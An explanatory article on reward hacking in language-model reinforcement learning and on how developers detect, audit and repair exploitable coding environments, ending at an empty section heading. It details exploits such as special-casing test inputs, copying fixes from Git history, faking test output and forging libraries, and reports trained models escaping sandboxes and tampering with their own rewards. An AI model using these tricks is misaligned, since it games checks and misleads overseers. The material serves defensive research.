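# Updating reward sources during training as policies learn to exploit them

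## What does it mean to refresh a reward source, and why is it needed?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training to teach skills such as writing code, solving math problems and answering questions the way people prefer. The model being trained is called the policy, and whatever assigns the scores is called the reward source.

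A policy sometimes earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and any way of doing it is an exploit. A developer who discovers an exploit can refresh the reward source, which means changing it while training continues, for instance by adding a missing test, retraining a scoring model or rewriting the grading instructions.

### The training loop

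In its simplest form, the training loop has three steps. The policy answers a prompt, the reward source scores the answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected score. The loop then repeats with the updated policy.

Coding tasks follow the same pattern but need more infrastructure. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that runs such tasks at scale. Each task consists of a bug report, a copy of the software repository from before the fix, and a set of tests. The policy runs commands and edits files in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When it stops, the trainer extracts its changes, applies them to a fresh copy in a second sandbox, runs the tests, and uses the result as the reward. The task, the workspace and the tests together make up one training environment. Other attempts continue while the algorithm updates the policy, so many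 are in progress at any moment.

### Four kinds of reward source

In classical reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed part of the world, like the rules of a game, and the agent's designer cannot change it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes this as one of the main differences from language model training, where developers usually build the reward themselves. Developers who build the reward can also revise it.

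A verifier is a program that checks an output, such as a test suite that returns 1 if a patch passes every test and 0 otherwise. A reward model is trained on preference labels to predict how good an output is. For example, it might train on many pairs of chat replies in which people marked the better one, then score new replies. A judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate outputs, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria). It might give a medical answer one point for naming the likely cause and another for advising the patient to see a doctor. A rater is a person who evaluates outputs, such as a contractor who picks the better of two summaries of the same article.

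Raters are too slow to score every output of a large training run, so their choices mostly reach the policy through a reward model. One run can also mix reward sources. According to Lambert, the last stage of training DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined verifiers for reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

### A coding task with a hole in its tests

Suppose someone files a bug report about a function that returns wrong results. The function takes a whole number *a*. For each smaller positive number *b*, it should combine *a* and *b* bit by bit in two different ways and find the greatest common divisor of the two results. It should then return the largest of these divisors. The tests check the function at *a* = 3 and *a* = 7, where the right answer is 1 in both cases.

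A policy can pass these tests by repairing the function, or with a line that returns 1 whenever *a* is one less than a power of two, as 3 and 7 are. That line also returns 1 at *a* = 15, where the right answer is 5. Lu, Mao and colleagues observed this shortcut in training on a task with just these two sample cases (*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, 2026).

The hole results from how developers make such tasks. They mostly collect past bug fixes from public repositories and keep the tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains. Those tests distinguish the broken code from one programmer's honest fix, but nobody wrote them to withstand thousands of attempts by a system rewarded for passing them. Other known exploits on such tasks include deleting or editing the tests, and making the program exit early with a status code that signals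 success.

### Why a fixed source decays

The tests for 3 and 7 give the same result for a given patch throughout training, but the share of the policy's patches for which that result is wrong changes.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r\* − r̃, where r\*(x, y) is the true value of output y on prompt x, which nobody can measure directly, and r̃(x, y) is the score that the reward source gives. Early in training, a high score usually goes with real quality. Optimisation then shifts the policy towards whatever r̃ scores highly, including outputs that it scores too highly.

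The arithmetic of a common training algorithm shows how strong that pull can be. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which both *Sandman* and Lu and colleagues use, has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with reward r receives the advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely, in proportion to its size. In a group of sixteen where eight attempts pass and earn 1, each passing attempt has an advantage of 1. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is about 3.9. Nothing in the formula depends on how it passed. On a hard task, where honest solutions are rare, a lone exploit therefore gets a very large push. Lu and colleagues found the corresponding pattern: in training without countermeasures, early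 hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Reward models also become less accurate because of distribution shift. A reward model has limited capacity, so training finds the parameters that best fit the outputs in its data. Once the policy produces different outputs, other parameters would fit better, and the old ones push the policy's updates in the wrong direction. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even with unlimited preference data and unlimited training, the process may fail to reach the best policy, because the data describes outputs the policy no longer produces. In the coding example, a reward model trained on patches written by human programmers may have had no training examples that special-case a family of numbers, and may score such a patch well because it is short and tidy.

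The result is overoptimisation, the stage at which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Unlike ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, overoptimisation makes the score misleading even on the training prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the idea to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

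Developers usually try to slow this with a penalty on drift. The training objective becomes

maximise E[r̃(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over the policy's outputs, KL measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty leaves the error in r̃ where it was. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, who trained a small model of 4 billion parameters on 256 repository tasks with various loopholes, a drift penalty postponed the onset of widespread hacking from step 72 to step 83. By the last ten steps the policy was hacking in about two thirds of its attempts with or without the penalty. The unpenalised policy had also gained nothing in real skill. On new tasks, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was a true solution stood at 21.7%, against 24.2% before training began, a difference well within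 the statistical error.

When a policy learns to exploit its reward source, one defence is to update the source as the policy changes. Wang, Tian and colleagues call this "evaluator–policy co-evolution" and list it as one of three main families of defence, alongside richer reward signals and limits on how hard the policy optimises. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general move from training reward models in isolation to updating them jointly with the policy. The survey warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts, so the process also needs outside evidence, such as fresh human preferences.

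### What a refresh looks like for each source

In the coding example, refreshing the verifier means adding a test that the function returns 5 at *a* = 15. The patch with the shortcut now gets no reward, and a correct repair still passes.

If a reward model scores the patches, the developer pairs examples of the shortcut with genuine repairs, has someone label the repairs as better, and trains the reward model further on those pairs. For a judge, the quickest refresh is to add a line to the rubric, perhaps an instruction to fail any patch that returns a constant for a class of inputs without computing it. The developer could also show the judge the results of running the patch on extra inputs, or switch to a stronger model. For human raters, the developer adds a guideline to run the function on an input that the tests leave out before choosing, trains the raters enough that they apply it,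 and collects a new round of ratings.

The new test affects only one task, but a retrained reward model or a new rubric line can change the score of every output it grades, including outputs on tasks that had no exploit. A developer therefore has far more to check before using either one.

### The five stages of refresh time

Refresh time is the time between an exploit's first appearance and the use of a corrected reward. It has five stages. The repair system that Lu and colleagues built for coding tasks is a convenient example because it completes all five without human help.

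1. Notice. Someone or something has to pick the exploit out from among the outputs that scored well. For tasks with few tests, the system writes five new inputs from the task description alone and runs the passing solutions on them. Where two solutions disagree, at least one is wrong.
2. Diagnose. The developer works out what let the exploit through and whether other tasks share the weakness. Here a language model of 32 billion parameters reads the repository, the suspicious code and the evidence from the first stage.
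3. Repair. The same model proposes a change. In the coding example it adds test inputs and obtains the expected answers by running a reference solution, a known correct answer to the task.
4. Check. The system accepts the change only if the task description and the existing tests remain intact, the exploit now fails, and known good solutions still pass. The model gets up to three tries.
5. Redeploy. The corrected version replaces the old one from a later training step onwards. The developer also has to decide what to do with the policy, which by then may have trained on the exploit for some time: carry on from where it is, or roll it back to an earlier saved version.

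On 32 tasks that had only two or three sample tests each, this procedure reduced hacking from 22.3% of attempts to 2.1%. Timing starts when the exploit first appears, which is usually before anyone notices it. A developer can time the last four stages fairly precisely but often has to reconstruct the first from old logs.

### A lopsided race

Training can easily run many attempts in parallel, and an exploit needs to turn up in only one of them to start earning reward. The small experiments by Lu and colleagues ran 256 attempts at every training step. Industrial runs are far larger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more than 80 million attempts across twelve production training jobs, an average of over six million each, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once.

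A repair has to get through all five stages, and any of them can be held up waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the resulting queue. By spring 2026, the company was making environments faster than its systems could vet them, and each flagged environment needed a human decision. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says that a deliberate search for exploits in coding environments found many that its developers had not seen in training and that their existing clean-up did not cover, so the queue is probably longer than it appears.

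Lu and colleagues deliberately delayed finished repairs to measure the effect of delay. With no delay, 0.06% of attempts over the whole run were hacks, and the policy truly solved 46.7% of new tasks within eight tries. These figures were 0.21% and 45.0% with a delay of 20 training steps, and 0.38% and 39.2% with a delay of 50. Hacking stayed rare in every case because the repairs still arrived before step 72, when hacking rose sharply in the unprotected run. The drop in solved tasks at 50 steps looks meaningful, though the error ranges overlap.

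In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents on long tasks, seven steps took 7.5 hours, or about an hour each. At that pace, a delay of 50 steps would last about two days, and a developer would have about three days before step 72. The small model's steps were surely quicker, and a larger model may find exploits sooner, so these are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

Repairs are much less effective once a policy has learned the exploit. Lu and colleagues began repairing environments when a policy was already hacking in 88.3% of its attempts. Hacking on the training tasks fell to zero within two steps because the corrected tests no longer rewarded it, but the policy still hacked 85.7% of the time on new tasks whose tests remained exploitable.

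### Fast is not the same as correct

A refresh can go wrong by leaving the exploit open, perhaps in a slightly different form, or by starting to withhold reward from honest work. The second error is easy to overlook because the measured rate of hacking falls.

Lu and colleagues compared repairing the tests with penalizing detected hacks. In a separate run, they used the detector that triggered their repairs to immediately cancel the reward of any flagged attempt. Hacking fell to 0.14% of attempts, but the detector reran each solution under a time limit, so correct programs that were too slow also lost their reward. It cancelled the rewards of more than ten times as many valid solutions as real hacks. The policy trained this way solved 38.3% of new tasks within eight tries, compared with 46.7% for the policy trained on repaired tests.

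The repair system received 448 false alarms from the same detector and rejected all of them at the checking stage. To be accepted, a repair must fail the flagged solution and pass another solution known to be correct. If the flagged solution is also correct, no fair test can do both. This check requires a correct solution to compare with, which coding tasks often include. Judges that grade essays and reward models for chat replies have nothing as firm to check against.

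Even a correct refresh does not stay correct indefinitely. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works well at the beginning of training may later fail to detect misbehaviour, because training against its verdicts favours whatever misbehaviour it misses.

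## How are training environments repaired after a reward hack is discovered?

Lu and colleagues could automate every stage of a repair partly because their coding tasks came with known correct solutions. Companies that train large models use many thousands of environments from several suppliers. Automated monitors flag suspicious ones, and people decide what each flag means and how to respond.

Much of the published evidence on repairing environments comes from benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that measure a model's skill. A coding benchmark task has the same parts as a coding environment (a repository, a task statement and hidden tests), so it breaks in the same ways. Benchmark maintainers also publish what they fixed and how much work it took, which companies rarely do for their training environments.

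### Noticing a suspicious result

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes an exploit found at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. During reinforcement learning, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public coding tasks, rose 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have topped the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected reward hacking and soon found the cause in the repositories' version history.

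Most exploits change the average score too little to stand out, so the developers of Reflection AI's Beam model compared attempts at the same task, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Nearly identical patches with different grades pointed to an unreliable verifier. If every attempt at a task failed, a judge investigated whether the task was hard or its statement, workspace or grading was faulty. Another judge checked whether successful attempts had exploited gaps in the tests.

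Anthropic began building monitors of this kind with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The company did not detect that model's tendency to reward hack until late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs.

Failed attempts can also reveal defects in a task. To produce *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the benchmark, its maintainers at Scale AI worked with Reflection AI (Dan, Da et al., 2026). They ran four combinations of model and agent software on all 731 tasks, and a judge attributed each failure to either the model or the task. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which an earlier audit had missed. In that audit, an agent compared each task's documents without running anything. Some defects appear only when a capable model writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

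Adams and colleagues had good early results with automated judges that looked for specific hacks, but those judges cannot flag a kind of hack that nobody has described. The team therefore also has people and agents continuously read samples of the model's work. It found that simple improvements to the human readers' tools, such as better displays of each attempt, helped a great deal in discovering new problems.

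### Diagnosing the fault

A flag usually doesn't show what is wrong with a task. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the statement passes and every other solution fails. An invalid task may reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones, and the cause may lie in the statement, the tests or the workspace. Over several rounds of review, they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The table shows the main defect in each of these 480 tasks.

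| Defect | Example | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the statement omits | The tests expect the name "Sample", but the statement never mentions dropping the ".app" ending | 119 | 22 |
| Statement contradicts the tests | The statement specifies one type of input and the test supplies another | 10 | 5 |
| Statement gives away the solution | The statement names the function and the block of code to change | 18 | 4 |
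| Tests miss part of the task | A cache that stores nothing passes, because the tests cover only its error handling | 1 | 33 |
| Verifier or workspace decides the score | An unrelated, unreliable test in the same file fails a correct patch | 228 | 19 |
| Other | | 15 | 6 |

Only 56 of the 480 tasks had leaked solutions, which make a task too easy, or incomplete tests, which let unfinished work pass. Most of the other defects can cause a correct solution to fail. The largest group is less serious than its size suggests, because 223 of its 228 repairs only changed grading files, for example to run the relevant tests instead of the whole repository's.

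The last round of automated audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours per task, checking whether the flags were justified. They recorded whether each claim was fully, partly or not at all correct, and cited the file and line that supported their verdict. High-priority flags received a second independent review, then a third review by the project team. The flags were wrong on 45 tasks, and on 26 of those they had incorrectly reported leaked solutions.

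The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes two judges that could shorten such disputes by trying to produce concrete counterexamples. The ambiguity judge looks for tests that accept only one of several reasonable readings of the task statement. Where practical, it writes a solution that follows another reading and shows that the verifier rejects it. The verifier-strength judge lists the task's requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then tries to write incomplete solutions that pass. A human reviewer can run either kind of counterexample, which is quicker than weighing an argument about what a test should cover.

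### Repairing the workspace

Poolside's model exploited Git, which most software projects use to record their changes as commits. To build a task from an old bug fix, a developer copies the repository and sets it back to the commit before the fix. Unless someone removes them, the copy still contains all the later commits up to the day of copying, including the fix. The model searched the whole history for a keyword from the task, found the right commit and printed the fix.

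Adams and colleagues closed this loophole by pruning all history outside the current branch. Cursor, which makes a code editor, goes further in its own evaluations by replacing the history with a single commit before the model begins and restoring the original only for scoring. Beam's developers removed later commits and other files that could reveal the reference solution. For tasks that asked the model to rebuild a working feature they had deleted, they also had adversarial agents search the workspace for surviving copies of the code.

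Pruning the history is easy, but the loophole stayed open for months. Users publicly reported it in 2025, first for the older benchmark SWE-bench and later for SWE-Bench Pro, yet it still affected Poolside in May 2026. Adams and colleagues found the same loophole in Multi-SWE-bench and partly in two other benchmarks, and sent corrections to the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench. Training environments that developers build from public repositories with the same methods can have the same loophole, and each affected environment must be repaired separately.

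Even with a clean history, a model with internet access can fetch the answer from the project's public page. When Dan and colleagues tested this, a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those solutions held up. Poolside found blocking awkward because installing software and running the verifier also required GitHub. The SWE-Bench Pro team got around this by opening the network during setup, restricting it to the model's own service while the model works, and reopening it for grading.

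Grading in a separate environment closes another large group of exploits. The original SWE-Bench Pro software ran the tests in the same sandbox that the model had used. In a demonstration, a script that edited no source code replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" and received full marks. Some models that could not download a software library put a forged version in the sandbox's local storage. The updated SWE-Bench Pro software tests only the model's patch, in a fresh copy of the task, as the *Sandman* service does. Beam's developers did the same in training.

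This repair does not remove a forgery inside the patch itself, because the patch carries it into the fresh copy. Dan and colleagues therefore also inspect patches for signs of forgery, such as large new folders that imitate an outside library.

Another shared repair was to have the verifier restore the test files before grading. Earlier task statements had told the model not to edit them. The change also fixed a bug that rejected some correct patches. These patches updated a data file that the hidden tests also needed to change, which kept the old verifier from installing its tests. Two models had lost 44 runs this way.

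The Beam team also had a judge examine the code and the verifier for evidence of hacking whenever a coding submission passed its tests, and confirmed hacks received zero reward. Such a judge is a useful stopgap because it can be used before anyone has repaired the task. However, it can wrongly deny reward to honest work, as happened when Lu and colleagues let a detector cancel rewards. Beam's judge may have a quite different error rate, because it reads the code, whereas their detector depended on a time limit.

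### Repairing or removing the task

A faulty statement is often simple to fix. In the example from the table, Dan and colleagues added that the program should drop the ".app" ending, and all five systems they compared then solved a task that none had solved before. Where a statement described the reference solution step by step, the engineers replaced the description with only the required behaviour. They required every edited statement to mention any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, without revealing how to implement it.

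The engineers would not change a test to match a statement, because a weaker test measures something different. With one exception, they did not write new tests either, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with incomplete tests. Incomplete tests let through shortcuts like the one in the greatest-common-divisor example. A training team may be more willing to add tests, as Lu and colleagues did, but machine-written tests can be wrong.

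Removing a hacked task is faster than repairing it because removal skips most of the repair and checking stages. The exploit stops earning reward almost as soon as someone has diagnosed it. Whenever the Beam team saw a new hack in a training run, it removed the affected tasks from the pool. The pool shrank over time, and the team considered the remaining tasks the best it could get. The loss may be larger than the number of removed tasks suggests, because hacks tend to appear first on hard tasks and a team that only removes tasks would gradually be left with easier ones.

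### Tests that reject correct work

Developers who tighten a verifier against cheating can easily make it too strict. OpenAI studied this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that developers had used since 2024 to report their models' coding skill. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or task statements of 59.4% of them.

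In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task was to make a diagram tool use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task statement never mentions, so working solutions that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the statement left out. One statement described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

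The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is lower. If the remaining tasks were all sound, the share would be about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%.

A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examined SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

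The engineers and the agents disagreed most about incomplete tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents chose in 4.1%. Automated audits may therefore be weakest on the defect that matters most for reward hacking.

Models had also scored 80.3% on the benchmark by then. If around 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed some of the broken ones. Incomplete tests explain part of this, and access to the answers probably explains more. In the earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered a required parameter from the project's release notes.

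Overly strict tests can reward cheating during training. Suppose a model attempts a task sixteen times, and the tests require a function name that the task description doesn't mention. Fifteen attempts write a correct fix and fail, while the sixteenth passes because it found the original fix in the Git history. Under GRPO, the cheating attempt receives an advantage of about 3.9, and each honest attempt receives a small negative one. Anthropic reports that environments where a model can cheat, or can succeed only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. A developer who makes the tests too strict while fixing an exploit may therefore create an environment that can be solved only by cheating.

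### Checking the repair

The simplest check runs two solutions whose correct scores are known. For each of Beam's terminal tasks, in which a model works through a command line, a script with the reference solution had to earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. Repeating the runs exposes unreliable verifiers. Dan and colleagues confirmed that every reference solution passed and every empty patch failed across the 642 tasks in their release.

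This check misses subtler defects. In the greatest-common-divisor example, the correct repair passes and an empty patch fails, so the task would be certified even though the exploit still works. The developer also has to rerun the exploit that prompted the repair and confirm that it fails. For terminal tasks, the Beam team gave an agent a catalogue of known hacks, had it try to get full reward without a proper solution, and dropped every task on which it succeeded.

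It is harder to check whether a repaired statement is clear enough. The SWE-Bench Pro maintainers gave the new text to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and accepted the edit only if that engineer's implementation passed the hidden tests. This takes far more work than rereading the statement, but experts who only read seem to miss many flaws. SWE-bench Verified came from such a review, in which three experts independently examined each of 1,699 tasks, and they missed the flaws that OpenAI later found.

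If an engineer succeeds in a blind test, that shows an honest solution can pass, but not that a dishonest one will fail. A repaired training environment needs to be checked for both.

### Returning environments to training

The last stage depends on how quickly a company can get many repairs through review. Beam's pool held at least 13,500 coding tasks. If auditors flagged 27% of them, as in the last round on SWE-Bench Pro, and each flag took two hours, the work would take roughly 7,300 hours, or eight weeks for 23 full-time engineers. That is longer than many training runs, including Beam's own reinforcement learning, which took four weeks.

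Anthropic ran into this limit in spring 2026, when defective environments piled up faster than it could remove or repair them. It had already rolled back three days of training in February because of reward hacking. It had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which Anthropic avoids because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company traced this accidental training to several misconfigurations in the software its environments share, so repairing individual tasks could not have fixed it.

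In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Its environment and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared software and introduced a specification that every environment and reward must meet, while environment owners tested and repaired their own environments. The company also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in training again.

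During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repair. OpenAI estimated a much higher share, about 30%, for SWE-Bench Pro, but the figures are hard to compare because Anthropic had already been filtering its environments before the freeze and its reviewers may have applied a different standard.

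To see what happens without such repairs, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked company and outside systems, and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

Anthropic stopped some environments again in the summer, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during misconfigured security evaluations. It paused higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. It designed the classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review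 or an updated classifier.

Human reviewers in the new process also mistook some correct flags for false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Stricter criteria should catch more real defects, but they also add work, because many flags are wrong. On SWE-Bench Pro, engineers rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks after checking the evidence line by line, and a reviewer with a long queue has less time to do that. Anthropic later said that reward hacking gets harder to monitor and reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

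## Can exploits be found and fixed before training begins?

Developers usually repair an environment after a model has exploited it. They can also search for exploits in advance by telling a model to pass each task's verifier without doing the task. Wherever the model succeeds, they repair or drop the task before training starts. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that earn the reward without doing the task. The Beam team ran a limited search of this kind by giving an agent a catalogue of known hacks.

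Searching for exploits before training is attractive because monitors miss many hacks during training. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) collected 3,632 hacks of command-line tasks and tested how well a language model monitor could tell them from honest attempts. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, the monitor caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the attacker's reasoning, but only 44% when it saw just the attacker's commands and their results.

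The auditor has to confirm that each success is an exploit, because a model told to cheat may solve the task legitimately. The three attacking models in *Terminal Wrench* passed the verifiers 4,848 times, and a judge classified a quarter of those passes as honest solutions. Nearly half of Claude Opus 4.6's passes were honest, compared with fewer than 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

### Attacking 49 coding tasks

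In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) confirmed exploits by running them instead of relying on a judge. The audit, first published in June 2026 and revised in November, covers 49 tasks from two of the twelve repositories in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, received the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the solution to avoid. It proposed up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each. Rajan ran the 127 patches rated at least 7 out of 10, and 25 of them passed, covering 14 tasks.

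A patch that passes may still be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the reference fix. A text comparison that ignored spacing and comments showed that five patches were copies of the reference fix. For the other 20, a language model wrote short programs that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan checked whether the patch and the reference fix gave the same results. An input of 15 would expose the shortcut in the greatest-common-divisor example. Eighteen patches differed on at least one input. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. In the audit's first version, Rajan had counted all 14 tasks and reported 28.6%.

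Some of the 18 patches blatantly exploited the tests. One checked which function had called it and changed its behaviour only for two named tests. Another returned the exact text that the test expected, whatever the input. But a patch can differ from the reference fix and still be reasonable, since programmers often change more than a bug report asks for. Rajan therefore also counted the tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the bug report mentions, which came to only 8.2%.

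Rajan then gave the same instructions to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and ran the attack three times. The table shows the average results.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the reference fix | Tasks where the difference affects an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the excerpt of the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

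The last row is closest to a training run, where the policy does not see the reference fix. In that condition, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the reference fix. The model may have memorised these public fixes, or repairing the bug may have been the shortest way to pass the tests.

Rajan also checked whether hackable tasks inflate the scores of real models, using the results of 134 systems on the same 49 tasks. The systems' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because those tasks were easier to pass by any means, honest or not. After Rajan accounted for this and pooled the three attacks, a modest effect remained.

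### Wrong fixes in released training data

A hackable task does harm only if the policy takes the shortcut. To see how often ordinary attempts do so, Rajan examined 5,016 attempts at coding tasks from the SWE-smith collection. Its developers had kept only attempts whose patches passed the tests, used them to train an open coding model, and released them.

Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the reference fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on an input described in the bug report. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. When a second model also reviewed them, the share judged wrong ranged from 6.4% (by both models) to 10.5% (by at least one). No person labelled these cases, so the range measures agreement between the models rather than accuracy.

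One wrong fix recognised the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a table. Another removed security checks from a login service. Rajan found similar wrong fixes in 5.4% of the patches checked from a second training set, R2E-Gym, and in at least 2.3% of a sample from a third, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. These rates are far below the audit's 57.8% because they measure how often a model trying to do the task produced a wrong patch that passed, whereas the audit measures how many tasks a determined attacker can break.

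### Repair tests that reject the correct fix

Rajan tried to repair the hackable tasks automatically. Sonnet 4 wrote new tests meant to reject each exploit, and the system ran each test on the reference fix before accepting the test. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. One test asserted that a text-encoding function should decode text. Others used the wrong import path or passed the same argument twice.

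A judge then decided whether each surviving test would block its exploit. Rajan checked these verdicts by running the tests on both the reference fix and the exploit. Across all four versions of the repair system, the judge gave 92 "blocks" verdicts, and running the tests could settle 61 of them. Of those 61, 31 were correct, 14 were wrong because the test rejected the reference fix, and 16 were wrong because the test accepted both the reference fix and the exploit. Even when the system had already discarded tests that failed on the reference fix, the judge was wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts (38%).

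In the version without that first filter, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. The audit's first version had relied on the judge and listed nine repairs out of eleven. Rajan also found that later versions of the system read exploits from a file that another run had overwritten, so many of their tests targeted the wrong patches. Neither this error nor the judge's mistakes produced a warning.

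Repair worked much better once Rajan required every new test, when run, to pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch. The system produced such a test for 290 of the 324 wrong patches that Rajan confirmed in the SWE-smith data. Lu and colleagues applied a similar rule during training. The rule guarantees that a repair stops the exploit it targets, though other wrong patches may still pass.

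The audit's three attacks with Sonnet 5.5 and its comparisons with the reference fixes cost $14.36 in model fees, about 29 cents per task, plus a few hours of computing. At that price, auditing the 13,500 coding tasks in Beam's pool would cost about $4,000, far less than a review by engineers. However, Rajan's attacker wrote only a few patches per task and could not test them. *Terminal Wrench* used agents that worked in the task's environment and averaged more than 20 attempts per task, which costs considerably more.

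### How long a clean audit lasts

The rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8% only because the attacker changed, since the tasks and instructions stayed the same. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker, and recommends that auditors name the attacker and repeat the attack. Repetition matters because a single run of Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, while the three runs together found 35. A training run can attempt each task many more times than these three runs did.

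A larger comparison, in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), also found that the share of tasks hacked depends on the attacking model. Three models attacked the same 102 command-line tasks, with three attempts per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37.3% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 68.6% and Claude Opus 5 87.3%. When Opus 5 could also read the verifier's code, it hacked all 102.

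A clean audit stops being reliable once the policy can find exploits that the attacker could not. This can happen within one training run, because the policy keeps improving after the audit. Developers can delay this by giving the attacker information that the policy will not have. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on tasks that reward fast programs for graphics chips. One verifier calculated speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the submitted program's. An attacker that could read the verifier slowed down the reference program and earned a reported speedup of almost 94,000 times. Attackers with access to the verifier found this kind of exploit twice, while none of 49 attempts without access did. Alternating attack and repair over many rounds can find still more exploits.

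Tasks can remain hackable even after an expensive repair. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, once with the tests visible and once without, and it hacked 23 of them. One of its patches replaced a program for rewriting search queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

Attacking models miss some verifiers that accept wrong output. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan took the reference solution's correct output, corrupted it in known ways, and submitted it to the verifier. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong output, and attacking models had not hacked any of those five tasks. One verifier gave full marks to a results table with every location missing, because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value. This method needs no language model, but it works only where a developer can say in advance how large an error the verifier should reject.

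### Other audits in 2026

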